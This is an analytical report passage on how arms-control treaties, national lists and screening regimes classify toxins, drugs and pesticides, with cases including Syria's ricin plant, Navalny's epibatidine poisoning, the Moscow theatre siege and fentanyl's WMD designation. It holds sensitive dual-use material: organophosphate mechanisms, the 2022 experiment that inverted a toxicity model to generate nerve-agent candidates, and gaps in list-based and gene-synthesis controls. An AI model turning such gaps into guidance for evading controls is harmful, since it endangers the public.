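Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar of chemical and biological weapons, made the best-known argument that the overlap does harm. In a 2008 article that Crowley and Dando quote, he granted that two treaties ought to control toxins better than one. In practice, he thought, the overlap let the people implementing each treaty drop anything the other covered, and so risked becoming "a gulf into which things disappear". He believed this was already happening to toxins.

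Crowley and Dando agree, and they also blame ambiguous wording, inconsistent implementation by governments and rapid progress in the relevant sciences for what they call a dangerous regulatory gap.

The opposing view is that both bans are comprehensive, so toxins are covered twice. A state can complain about a toxin weapon under either treaty, and an offender has to evade both. The OPCW's 2014 group made a similar argument about new agents in general, noting that the general purpose criterion would still cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet developed.

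These positions conflict less than they appear to. Crowley and Dando accept that the treaties were meant to be comprehensive, and nobody claims that the BWC has working inspections. They disagree about how officials respond to a toxin case. On Robinson's account, the chemical and biological sides should each tend to leave it to the other, whereas on the double-cover view at least one of them should take it up.

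Crowley and Dando cite a 2018 paper in which scientists from India's defence research organisation and related bodies argued that the BWC had banned most disease-causing agents. The scientists proposed searching stinging plants for substances that might serve as future biological weapons for self-defence. Their argument rested on a misreading, because the BWC bans toxin weapons just as firmly as weaponised bacteria. The example shows that defence scientists can overlook the treaty's coverage of toxins despite its comprehensive wording. It does not show officials passing responsibility to another office, and a few research papers do not establish a government's policy.

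### Syria's ricin facility

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve agent attack on its own population that August. It declared its stockpile in October. According to Crowley and Dando, the initial declaration gave inadequate information about Syria's work on toxins. Western officials with access to intelligence told the press that ricin was one of their concerns.

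In April 2014, the OPCW's Director-General set up a team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. By late July, Syria had added to the declaration a ricin production facility, which the OPCW later identified as Al-Maliha. Syria declared it as a chemical weapons production facility, so the CWC required its destruction under OPCW verification. In July 2018, the OPCW reported that it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, including Al-Maliha.

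This is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of Robinson's claim. The OPCW could have treated a toxin plant as a matter for the BWC, but it pursued the question and got the facility destroyed. Ricin's listing on Schedule 1 probably helped, because nobody could easily argue that it was outside the CWC.

The Syrian case offers only limited support for the double-cover view, because two treaties provide double cover only against states that have joined both. Syria had signed the BWC but had not ratified it, so only the CWC fully bound it.

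Crowley and Dando also point to two questions that the OPCW's work left open. The first is whether Syria disposed of all its ricin before the CWC took effect for it, as it said. Because Syria declared no remaining ricin, the OPCW had no stockpile to verify or destroy, and outsiders had to take the earlier disposal largely on trust. The second is whether Syria made the ricin for medical purposes such as cancer research, as it also said. That claim is hard to reconcile with Syria's declaration of the plant as a weapons production facility, because the CWC's definition of such a facility excludes a single small-scale plant making Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. If the work was purely medical, Syria could have tried to prove it and keep the plant.

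The status of toxins does not explain all of this, because Syria's declarations were incomplete for chemical weapons generally. *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff had raised about the declarations since 2014 were still unresolved. It describes large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions but does not link any particular issue to ricin. Syria's new authorities have since handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, which might eventually clarify what Al-Maliha was for.

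### Epibatidine and the death of Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, the United Kingdom, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, in samples from his body.

In the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments say the toxin's presence was conclusively confirmed and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death. They argue that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him, since he died in one of its prisons. The finding comes from national laboratories, and in March the OPCW's Director-General still called the toxin "reportedly identified".

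The governments accused Russia of violating both the CWC and the BWC, but the only formal step in their statement is a letter to the OPCW about a breach of the CWC. The BWC's procedures may help explain this choice, because a party can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Russia used the overlap between the treaties in its defence. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider reported in *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения в отравлении* that Russia's OPCW ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the poisoning accusation as absurd. He also said that toxins, including epibatidine, fall under the BWC and so cannot be discussed at the OPCW.

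The Director-General disagreed, replying to the five governments on 2 March that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. Eight days later, he told the Executive Council that the OPCW should deal with any toxin used in this way and that the BWC might also apply.

The Director-General's argument is much stronger than Russia's. Russia's reading is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1, since both come from living organisms. It also implies that the OPCW had no authority to oversee the destruction of Syria's ricin facility.

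His terms were slightly odd, though, because he called epibatidine a toxic chemical if it comes from a laboratory and a "biotoxin" if it comes from a frog. Most definitions count a synthetic copy as a toxin too, and chemists have been able to synthesise epibatidine since the 1990s, when researchers were looking for new painkillers. But he added that the distinction made no difference to the ban. This is useful in practice because the joint statement does not specify whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory, and the CWC doesn't require anyone to find out.

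On 5 March the five governments filed a request under Article IX of the CWC, which lets a state seek clarification from another through the Executive Council. The Council's chairperson had it forwarded to Russia the same day. The Council met from 10 to 13 March, heard statements from both sides and decided "to remain seized of the matter", which means keeping the case open. The Czech Republic (2026) told the meeting that the poisoning, as the five governments described it, was a grave breach of the CWC.

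In July, the European Union sanctioned six Russian scientists and military researchers over the development of chemical weapons, epibatidine in particular, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Евросоюз ввел санкции против шести россиян, причастных к смерти Навального* (2026). ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned nine people and entities days later, also for developing chemical weapons. By then, governments that had accused Russia of breaking two treaties were presenting the matter mainly as a chemical weapons case.

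Robinson feared that officials would let toxin cases drop. In this case the OPCW's leadership said it was responsible for handling the matter, and Russia, the accused state, argued that it should not be. The overlap between the treaties let Russia raise this objection, but the matter stayed on the Council's agenda.

The overlap was probably not the main obstacle to an answer from Russia either. An earlier attempt on Navalny's life, in August 2020, involved Novichok, a synthetic nerve agent that is clearly not a toxin. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the OPCW verified the presence of a Novichok-class agent in that case. Switzerland (2026) told the Council that past requests for clarification about the 2020 poisoning under the same article had still gone unanswered. If Russia will not answer questions about an undisputed chemical weapon, it is unlikely to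 be more forthcoming about a toxin, whichever treaty applies.

Syria and Navalny are only two cases, and both drew intense attention from powerful governments. The argument that the treaties leave a gap mostly concerns less visible activity, such as work on an unlisted toxin in a laboratory that inspectors have no routine reason to visit. Neither case is much help in estimating how often that happens. The evidence so far suggests that coverage by both treaties works tolerably well once somebody makes an accusation, but does little to uncover a programme nobody has noticed.

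### Divided responsibility inside one government

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found that US efforts against toxins are also divided, across the agriculture, defence, law enforcement and public health sectors, which it said often work in isolation. Its recommendations assign work to eleven senior officials, from the attorney general to the secretary of agriculture.

The Commission's clearest example is the country's network of public health laboratories, which has separate branches for biological and chemical threats. The biological laboratories identify ricin itself, while the chemical laboratories confirm a patient's exposure to it by measuring ricinine, a small molecule also found in the castor plant. The same poisoning can therefore count as biological or chemical, depending on the test used.

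This arrangement makes technical sense because detecting a protein and measuring a small molecule take different methods. But the Commission reports that hospitals have no guidelines for dealing with the two branches, so doctors may not know which one to contact, and this can delay confirmation of an attack.

The evidence for the wider claim is mostly qualitative. The Commission relied on interviews, published literature and its members' experience. It used no quantitative methods and did not review classified material. It makes a plausible case that responsibility is scattered, but it doesn't measure how much delay the division causes or identify an attack that officials mishandled because of it.

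The Commission wants the United States to promote the CWC as the main international mechanism for investigating toxin events. It also wants Washington to nominate eight more toxins for Schedule 1: epibatidine and the seven of the OPCW advisers' nine toxins that are not already listed there. Listing them would give the OPCW grounds to check declared holdings routinely and make Russia's jurisdictional argument about epibatidine even harder to sustain. But it would also put botulinum toxin, which has a large medical market, under the CWC's strictest rules, and the Commission expects that some states might resist a longer list.

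A longer list would not solve the general problem either. The Commission points out that epibatidine was missing from the OPCW advisers' assessment of toxins, so even a Schedule that included all nine of their priorities would have left it out. It therefore also wants the OPCW to develop methods that can detect toxins whether or not they are on a Schedule.

Domestically, the Commission recommends a national intelligence estimate on toxins, separate from those on biological and chemical weapons, which would make toxins a third category for intelligence analysts. In the same recommendation, however, it places toxins within biological intelligence and assigns their international verification to the chemical treaty. Each choice has a practical justification, but together they preserve some of the division that the Commission criticises.

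## Drugs and pesticides as borderline chemical threats

Drugs and pesticides are hard to classify, mostly for a different reason than toxins are. Almost everyone agrees that fentanyl and phosphorus-based insecticides are chemicals, but people disagree about when they should count as chemical weapons, because hospitals and farmers legally buy them in large quantities.

Drugs and pesticides act on specific biological targets, such as a receptor on a nerve cell or an enzyme. A drug company and a weapons programme may therefore be interested in the same target, and sometimes only the dose separates a useful effect from a lethal one. Medicines agencies already license drugs, UN treaties control narcotics, and agricultural and environmental agencies approve pesticides, so anyone who wants to treat one of these products as a weapon has to explain what that label would add.

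### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, Chechen rebels seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and took more than 900 people hostage. Russian security forces ended the siege by releasing a drug into the building as an aerosol. The drug acted on the central nervous system (CNS). Most of the hostages survived, but according to Crowley and Dando, the drug killed more than 120 and left many others with lasting health problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) describes the drug as reportedly a form of fentanyl.

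The CWC also covers temporary incapacitation, so a drug meant only to make people unconscious can still be a chemical weapon. Schedule 2 includes one incapacitating agent, BZ, which causes confusion and hallucinations and which the United States once stockpiled, but fentanyl is not on any of the Schedules.

The legal argument about Moscow concerned the CWC's exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement is broader than riot control, so a government could argue that its police may use more than tear gas. Russia has gone further, saying that the CWC does not regulate law-enforcement use of CNS-acting weapons at all. This is hard to reconcile with the text, because the rule that the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose applies to law enforcement too.

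The CWC defines riot control agents as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that CNS-acting drugs do not meet this definition. Their effects go beyond brief irritation of the senses, and the Moscow deaths showed that they may not wear off.

Like Russia, the United States took an interest in such weapons. Crowley and Dando report that it studied them on and off from the 1970s to the early 2000s, for both military and police use. They found no evidence that the country had developed or fielded any, and in 2013 it renounced the whole category.

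### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

Switzerland, Australia and the United States led a campaign to rule out the law-enforcement argument. The campaign took years, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). On 1 December 2021, the CWC's member states adopted a decision on the subject by 85 votes to 10, though fewer than half of the treaty's 193 parties voted in favour. OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors.

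The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares aerosolised use of these chemicals "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It relies on the Scientific Advisory Board's explanation of why the chemicals can have a very low safety margin. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people vary in their response, and police need the drug to work quickly. In a crowded theatre, a dose that reliably disables an armed man may well kill someone else.

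The decision does not address other permitted uses of the same drugs, such as medicine, or ways of giving them other than as an aerosol. States acknowledged that it rests on current science and asked the Board to keep reviewing the subject. In principle, better evidence on safety could reopen the question.

The decision identifies chemicals by the part of the body they act on and by how police deliver them, which none of the six tests for separating chemical from biological threats does. One advantage is that the decision would seem to cover a bioregulator that acted on the brain as readily as it covers fentanyl, without anyone first having to settle whether the bioregulator was a toxin.

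Russia had set out its objections in March, when the draft had 32 sponsors. Its strongest objection, in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), was that the draft neither listed CNS-acting chemicals nor gave criteria for recognising them. Russia argued that almost any chemical that affects a person involves the central nervous system, since nerves connect the brain to the rest of the body. Iran (2021) also complained of "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties".

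The missing definition is a weakness because a state could make an accusation without showing that the chemical was covered. But Russia wanted a list in a treaty whose drafters had deliberately avoided relying on one. The Scientific Advisory Board had also answered the anatomical point reasonably well by limiting the term to chemicals that act *primarily* on the central nervous system. Tear gas would not qualify because it irritates nerve endings in the eyes and airways.

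Russia also argued that three UN drug treaties already cover anaesthetics, sedatives and painkillers such as fentanyl, and that the OPCW would be intruding on the work of the bodies that run them. This argument is no stronger than the similar one Russia made about epibatidine five years later. The drug treaties restrict the supply of fentanyl to medical and scientific users, but they do not determine whether police may spray it into an occupied building such as a theatre.

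Opponents also objected that the decision would harm medicine, farming and trade. Russia pointed out that companies were developing inhaled versions of insulin, opioids and migraine drugs. The adopted text addresses this objection fairly directly by applying only to law enforcement.

Russia's position on the weapons themselves was inconsistent. It criticised Western research into incapacitating weapons for police, arguing that incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals under the CWC. That argument supports the decision Russia was opposing. Russia then warned that a ban would take away a tool against terrorists, arguing that only inhaled chemicals could neutralise people quickly and reversibly.

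After the vote, Russia's envoy Alexander Shulgin said that the decision contradicted the CWC and would have no "political and practical" consequences, TASS reported. He put the number of CNS-acting substances at about 10,000, while in March Russia had written of hundreds of thousands of compounds. This difference lends some support to Russia's complaint that nobody had defined the group.

Russia had also argued that such a change required a formal amendment, which each state would then have to ratify. The sponsors held that they were only interpreting a condition already in the treaty. Their view seems more plausible to me, but the practical result is similar either way. Such a decision has no inspectorate of its own, and it puts political pressure mainly on governments that accept it.

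### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

On 15 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic".

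Trump gave federal departments five instructions in the order:

- The attorney general is to pursue trafficking cases, with heavier sentences where appropriate.
- The State and Treasury departments are to act against traffickers' assets and the banks that serve them.
- The secretary of war and the attorney general are to decide whether the threat justifies military resources for law enforcement.
- The armed forces are to add fentanyl to their plans for chemical incidents inside the United States.
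- The Department of Homeland Security is to look for smuggling networks with intelligence normally meant for weapons proliferation.

The order covers only "illicit" fentanyl, which it defines as fentanyl made, distributed or held for sale in violation of US drug law, so it excludes hospital fentanyl. Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that US law puts fentanyl in Schedule II, a category for drugs with accepted medical uses and a high risk of abuse. (The US drug schedules are unrelated to the CWC's.) The same molecule can therefore be a medicine or a WMD, much as phosgene can be a plastics ingredient or a weapon under the CWC. But the CWC's classification depends on whether the holder has a hostile purpose, while the order's depends on whether the holder has broken drug law, which most illegal sellers do without intending to poison their customers.

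The main federal statute on WMD crimes, as quoted by Native News Online, covers a weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury". A president cannot change that wording by executive order, and Trump's executive order requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Prosecutors bringing a WMD charge would still have to prove that the fentanyl was a weapon under the statute, which would be difficult in an ordinary trafficking case.

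Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, a think tank commentary, argues that the order now lets the administration bring WMD terrorism charges against members of the two main Mexican cartels. That probably overstates what the designation does by itself, though it may well encourage prosecutors to try. In October 2026, STL.News' *Fentanyl WMD Order Changes U.S. Fight With China* still described drug laws as central to prosecutions. STL.News is a small outlet, so this is only modest evidence of what prosecutors are doing.

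Supporters of the designation point first to the number of deaths. In 2022, a commission set up by Congress compared synthetic opioids to "a slow-motion weapon of mass destruction". Trump said at the signing that 200,000 to 300,000 people die every year, according to TRT World's *Trump classifies fentanyl as 'weapon of mass destruction'*. Official US figures are far lower, with overdose deaths from all drugs peaking at roughly 110,000 a year, but even these far exceed the toll of any modern chemical attack. However, a death toll measures harm without showing that anyone used the drug as a weapon, and tobacco would also qualify if deaths were enough.

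The possibility of a deliberate attack is a better reason to involve weapons specialists. In the Moscow siege, an aerosolised drug, reportedly of the fentanyl family, killed more than a hundred people in one building. However, the Congressional Research Service had concluded in 2022 that US law already prohibited making or trafficking in weaponised fentanyl, and that the executive branch did not appear to need a statutory WMD label to take further action. The order's instruction to update chemical-incident plans addresses this threat, but the government could have updated them without calling every illegal shipment a WMD.

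The argument over designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is also administrative. In 2019, the head of the Homeland Security office for countering WMD proposed in a memorandum to apply the office's staff and equipment to fentanyl. Brookings reports that agencies including the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) resisted a designation during Trump's first term, saying their existing tools were adequate. By the time the designation was signed, the DEA's administrator was defending it in the agency's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025).

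Most of the criticism concerns what the label might lead officials to do. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned of militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. An expert told PolitiFact that the order might serve as a "political hook for military action", but that presidents already claimed such broad powers that they hardly needed one. The O'Neill Institute (2022), a health law centre at Georgetown University, had called an earlier proposal "counterproductive" for reducing overdose deaths. Brookings says that many dealers are users who share drugs with friends, and that the threat of a WMD charge might stop them from calling an ambulance when someone overdoses.

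Brookings also raises an objection that applies to taxonomies generally. Other synthetic opioids are even more potent than fentanyl, so a government that classifies fentanyl as a WMD has little reason not to classify them too. If the class came to include a large part of the illegal drug trade, agencies might pay less attention to nuclear, biological and conventional chemical weapons. There is little evidence of this so far. The US drug control strategy for 2026 repeats the label, according to Vanguardia's *Fentanilo es catalogado como arma de destrucción masiva por Estados Unidos*.

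### Organophosphate insecticides and nerve agents

Pesticides are historically closer to chemical weapons than drugs are. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides in the 1930s when he discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin. In the early 1950s, British insecticide research produced amiton, which proved too toxic for farm use, and related work led to the nerve agent VX. The nerve agents and insecticides from this research are organophosphates, the family of phosphorus compounds mentioned earlier.

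Organophosphate pesticides and nerve agents also share a biological target. Nerves signal to muscles by releasing acetylcholine, which an enzyme then breaks down so that the muscle can relax. Organophosphates block this enzyme, so the signal continues, the muscles stop working properly, and the victim may suffocate. Insects depend on the same enzyme, so a compound that kills them can also kill people. Insecticide makers look for compounds that harm insects at doses people can tolerate, while the military programmes wanted compounds that were especially toxic to people. Doctors treat Alzheimer's disease with milder drugs that block the same enzyme. Classifying by target would therefore put a medicine, a farm product and a weapon in one group.

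The CWC distinguishes drugs and pesticides from chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Herbicides fall outside its definition of a toxic chemical, although Costanzi notes that the treaty's preamble recognises an existing prohibition on using them as a method of warfare. Read literally, the definition includes insecticides, because it covers harm to animals and insects are animals. Insecticides remain lawful because agriculture is one of the treaty's permitted purposes.

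The inspection rules also sort chemicals roughly by danger. VX, like sarin, is on Schedule 1. Amiton is on Schedule 2, and states must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than 100 kilograms of it a year. Ordinary organophosphate insecticides are not on any Schedule, but many of the plants that make them must still be declared. The 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled organic chemicals drops to 30 tonnes for those that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The lower threshold is a reasonable way to find plants with relevant equipment and experience, though it also covers many with no connection to weapons.

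Separate rules treat pesticides as hazards to farm workers, consumers and wildlife. WHO sorts pesticides into hazard classes, largely by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets governments decide in advance whether to accept imports of certain hazardous pesticides. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts chemicals that persist in the environment, and in 2025 its parties agreed to add chlorpyrifos, a widely used organophosphate insecticide.

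These rules use the toxicity threshold that the CWC's drafters avoided. This is reasonable because a farm worker who inhales a pesticide needs protection regardless of anyone's intentions. In July 2013, 23 children in the Indian state of Bihar died after eating a school lunch that contained the organophosphate monocrotophos, which acts on the same enzyme as sarin. Nobody had a hostile purpose, and the authorities treated the deaths as an ordinary criminal case.

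Dividing the work between the two regimes works fairly well for most pesticides, but it can miss a buyer who intends to use one on people. Pesticide inspectors check whether a product is safe to use as directed and have little reason to ask about a buyer's intentions. OPCW inspectors might ask about hostile purposes, but they visit factories, not farm suppliers.

### Biological pesticides

Some pesticides are living organisms or natural poisons, which again raises the question of whether to class them as chemical or biological. The best-known example is *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that makes proteins toxic to certain insects. Farmers spray it on crops, and seed companies have put its toxin genes into maize and cotton. Bt is a close relative of the anthrax bacterium, but farmers have used it for decades with a good safety record.

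A Bacillus thuringiensis (Bt) spray counts as biological by origin, molecular type and manufacture. The way it causes harm is less clearly biological, because its proteins poison the insect's gut and the bacterium may then multiply in the dying insect. Pesticide regulators approve it, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) permits it because pest control is a peaceful purpose. A plant with the toxin gene is harder to classify, because it contains the bacterial toxin but no bacterium, and nobody applies the toxin as a separate product.

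The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a category of biological pesticides that includes microbes, protective substances made by engineered plants, and natural substances that control pests without poisoning them, such as insect scents that disrupt mating. Pyrethrum, which comes from chrysanthemum flowers, does not qualify because it is a poison. Weapons taxonomies, by contrast, often treat natural poisons as biological because of their origin. Both rules suit their purposes. The EPA excludes natural poisons because its biological category lets regulators ask for less safety data on products that are likely to be low-risk.

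With biological pesticides, too, the method of manufacture is a poor guide to intent. Iraq's al-Hakam plant made anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards, Iraq presented it as a factory for animal feed and biological pesticides, and UN inspectors supervised its destruction in 1996. Iraq's explanation was plausible enough to need investigating, because legitimate companies grow bacteria in the same kinds of fermenter.

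### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Drug developers normally try to avoid toxicity, and many use software to predict it before they make a new molecule. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described an experiment with software that proposed molecules and scored them. The software normally gave lower scores to molecules it predicted to be toxic, but for the experiment the researchers made it give them higher scores. They reported that it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents and many unfamiliar molecules.

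The experiment was a useful warning about how little separates a tool for finding medicines from one for finding poisons. But the researchers did not make or test any of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the software predicted. The experiment also did not show that anyone could produce them, keep them stable or use them as weapons.

Sceptics replied that designing a poison was never the main difficulty, since existing nerve agents are already extremely lethal. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, partly supports this view. A list of candidate molecules provides none of the ingredients, specialised equipment, supply chains or practical skill gained through experience that the report says illicit production has historically required.

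The sceptics' reply is weaker against the worry that a new molecule might not be on any control list. The OPCW group estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents could be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The CWC's general purpose criterion would still ban them as weapons, but customs officers and suppliers who work from lists might not recognise them. The experiment is therefore more of a problem for list-based controls than for the treaty's underlying ban.

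The OPCW group also looked beyond molecular design and found that AI tools can now help plan how to make a chemical. This lowers a technical barrier that the 2022 experiment did not address. The group was concerned about combining such tools with cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the physical work. An earlier RAND Corporation study identified 15 organisations offering such services. If customers no longer need to buy chemicals or equipment themselves, officials who monitor those purchases will see less of this activity.

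This is a reasonable account of how the risk could grow, but it does not measure how much the risk has grown. The group relied mainly on published research and 26 presentations, and much of what it wrote is about what the tools may or could do. It did not report a test of how much the tools help someone trying to make a weapon succeed.

The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for chemical synthesis and identify signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise. It also suggested using such tools defensively, to map molecules similar to known chemical warfare agents and predict how to detect them. This could help the OPCW prepare for an unfamiliar agent, but the map would also be dual use, so the OPCW would have to protect it.

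The group took some of its ideas for safeguards from biology. It cited a proposal to test biological AI models for especially dangerous abilities before release, and thought that vendors of chemical synthesis tools might adopt something similar. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report and asked that all CWC members take part in the follow-up work. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so for now it can encourage but not require vendors to run such tests.

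## How national lists, research rules and gene-synthesis screening classify agents

A customs officer or laboratory inspector usually can't tell what a customer intends, so the general purpose criterion is of limited use to them. They need rules about things they can check, and governments have written these in three ways. A list-based rule names the agents it covers. A function-based rule describes something dangerous that a material can do, such as carry the genetic instructions for a toxin. A consequence-based rule describes the harm that might follow from an activity, whichever agent it involves.

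Saxitoxin, the shellfish poison, is a useful example for comparing national lists, research rules and gene-synthesis screening. It is a small molecule, but national lists generally group it with pathogens.

### Lists of named agents

Laboratories in the United States must register with the government to hold any of the pathogens and toxins it lists as "select agents". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* puts toxins and pathogens in one alphabetical sequence, with ricin just before the bacterium that causes epidemic typhus and saxitoxin just after the coronaviruses. The health and agriculture departments run the programme together, but only the health department currently regulates the nine toxins on the list.

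A laboratory mainly has to check which pathogens it has, but with toxins it also has to check the amount. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* exempts up to 500 milligrams of saxitoxin, but only 1 milligram of the far more potent botulinum toxin. An exemption by weight would make little sense for a bacterium, which can multiply. So although the program lists toxins with living things, it regulates them much like chemicals. The exception is DNA that can produce a working toxin, which has no exempt amount.

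The guidance also covers modified toxins that remain about as poisonous as the originals. This partly closes the loophole Pearson illustrated with altered fentanyl.

According to the Federal Register, officials deciding whether to list an agent consider, among other criteria, how readily scientists can alter it genetically and how heavily it would burden the health care system. The first criterion suits a virus much better than saxitoxin, which has no genes. The criteria seem to have been written with pathogens in mind and applied to toxins as well.

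The Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates national export controls on goods that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. It began in 1985 with 15 members and focused on chemicals. In the late 1980s, the discovery that Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta led to much stricter controls (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2025). According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, the group began to address biological weapons in 1990, after growing evidence that weapons programmes were also diverting biological materials.

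The Australia Group still has separate chemical and biological lists. Its *Export Control List* (2025) contains 91 precursors, the chemicals from which someone might make a chemical weapon, so it leaves out finished agents such as sarin. It also contains no toxins. The biological list names the harmful agents themselves. The *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. Toxins are finished poisons, so they don't fit on a list of precursors. That may explain their placement as well as any theory about what makes something biological does.

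Britain also groups toxins with pathogens for domestic security. A schedule to its 2001 anti-terrorism act, headed *Pathogens and toxins*, includes ricin and saxitoxin.

US export rules list ricin and saxitoxin with biological agents but also control them as chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), which amends those rules, keeps both toxins in the entry for human and animal pathogens. Because both are on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporters also need a licence on those grounds, even to ship to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom. The Bureau generally refuses to license exports of either toxin to countries outside the convention.

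The same rule added automated peptide synthesisers, machines that chemically assemble chains of amino acids. The Bureau was concerned that newer machines can make longer chains and so might produce controlled protein toxins. It therefore listed them with the equipment for handling biological materials, although their process is chemical. This classifies the machines by what they might produce rather than how they produce it, which is the reverse of the manufacturing test.

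Lists cover only the agents that someone has thought to add. The Australia Group agreed at its 2023 plenary to control neosaxitoxin, a close relative of saxitoxin that causes similar symptoms, and the United States brought the change into force on 23 December 2024. Epibatidine, the frog toxin that five European governments linked in February 2026 to Alexei Navalny's death, was still missing from the biological list dated 27 March and is not a US select agent. At its June plenary, the Australia Group (2026) expressed concern about the poisoning, discussed the convergence of chemistry and biology, and continued to revise its lists.

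Six weeks is not long for an international body to act, and epibatidine's absence from the list in March doesn't mean the group had rejected it. But the delay shows that somebody usually has to recognise a threat before it is listed, and sometimes that happens only after a death.

### A ricin case in court

Prosecutors must decide which statute covers ricin before they can charge anyone with making a weapon of it. In Ohio, they charged Jeff Levenderis under biological weapons law. After a four-day trial, a jury convicted him of possessing the "biological toxin ricin" for use as a weapon, according to *Akron Man Convicted Of Possessing Ricin For Use As A Weapon*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio.

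An appeals court later compared Levenderis's conduct with that of Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door knob and mailbox. The US Supreme Court threw out Bond's chemical weapons conviction in 2014, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe what she did as deploying a chemical weapon. Courthouse News reported that the appeals court thought the danger of ricin and Levenderis's plans for it did fit the ordinary meaning of "biological weapon".

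The two courts mainly considered whether the conduct was serious enough to involve a weapon at all. Neither had to decide whether a plant poison is more biological than chemical, so the Levenderis ruling is weak evidence about where ricin belongs. It does show that a court had no particular difficulty applying the biological label to ricin, even though ricin is not infectious.

Other prosecutors have used the chemical label. In 2003, a federal court in Washington State convicted Kenneth Olsen of possessing both a chemical weapon and a biological weapon, based on about a gram of ricin. In Britain, the white supremacist Ian Davison pleaded guilty to producing a chemical weapon after police found a jar of ricin, according to the ADL, a US organisation that tracks extremism. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Los Angeles County Man Attempts to Obtain Toxin Ricin* quotes a statement in which the US attorney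 called ricin both a "biological toxin" and a "deadly chemical agent".

This flexibility does less harm in court than it would in an inspection system, where inspectors need to know in advance which laboratories to visit. A prosecutor already has a suspect and a substance and needs only one statute that fits.

### Gene-synthesis screening

Researchers often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies screen orders with software that compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an employee examines the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

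The simplest screening database lists the genetic sequences of regulated agents. But pathogens share many genes with harmless relatives. A gene that helps the anthrax bacterium digest sugar might also occur in an ordinary soil bacterium, and screeners learn very little from finding it in an order. So they increasingly look for "sequences of concern", which encode a toxin or help an organism cause disease.

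A 2024 US framework planned to make this change in stages. It first focused on sequences from regulated agents, and from October 2026 it was to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they came from a listed agent. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

The Australia Group's biological list has a similar provision for genes. For a virus, it controls any gene specific to a listed species. For a bacterium or fungus, the gene must also be a significant hazard in itself or be able to make another organism more capable of causing disease. For a toxin, it controls any gene that encodes the toxin or one of its subunits. A list can therefore include function-based rules, so the two approaches overlap.

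Gene screening suits protein toxins because genes encode proteins directly. The castor plant has a gene for ricin, and a screener can recognise an order for it. Organisms make saxitoxin with a series of enzymes, and their genes encode those enzymes rather than the toxin itself. The main controls on saxitoxin therefore apply to the substance, and include the select agent rules and the Schedules. Synthetic poisons such as sarin have no genes.

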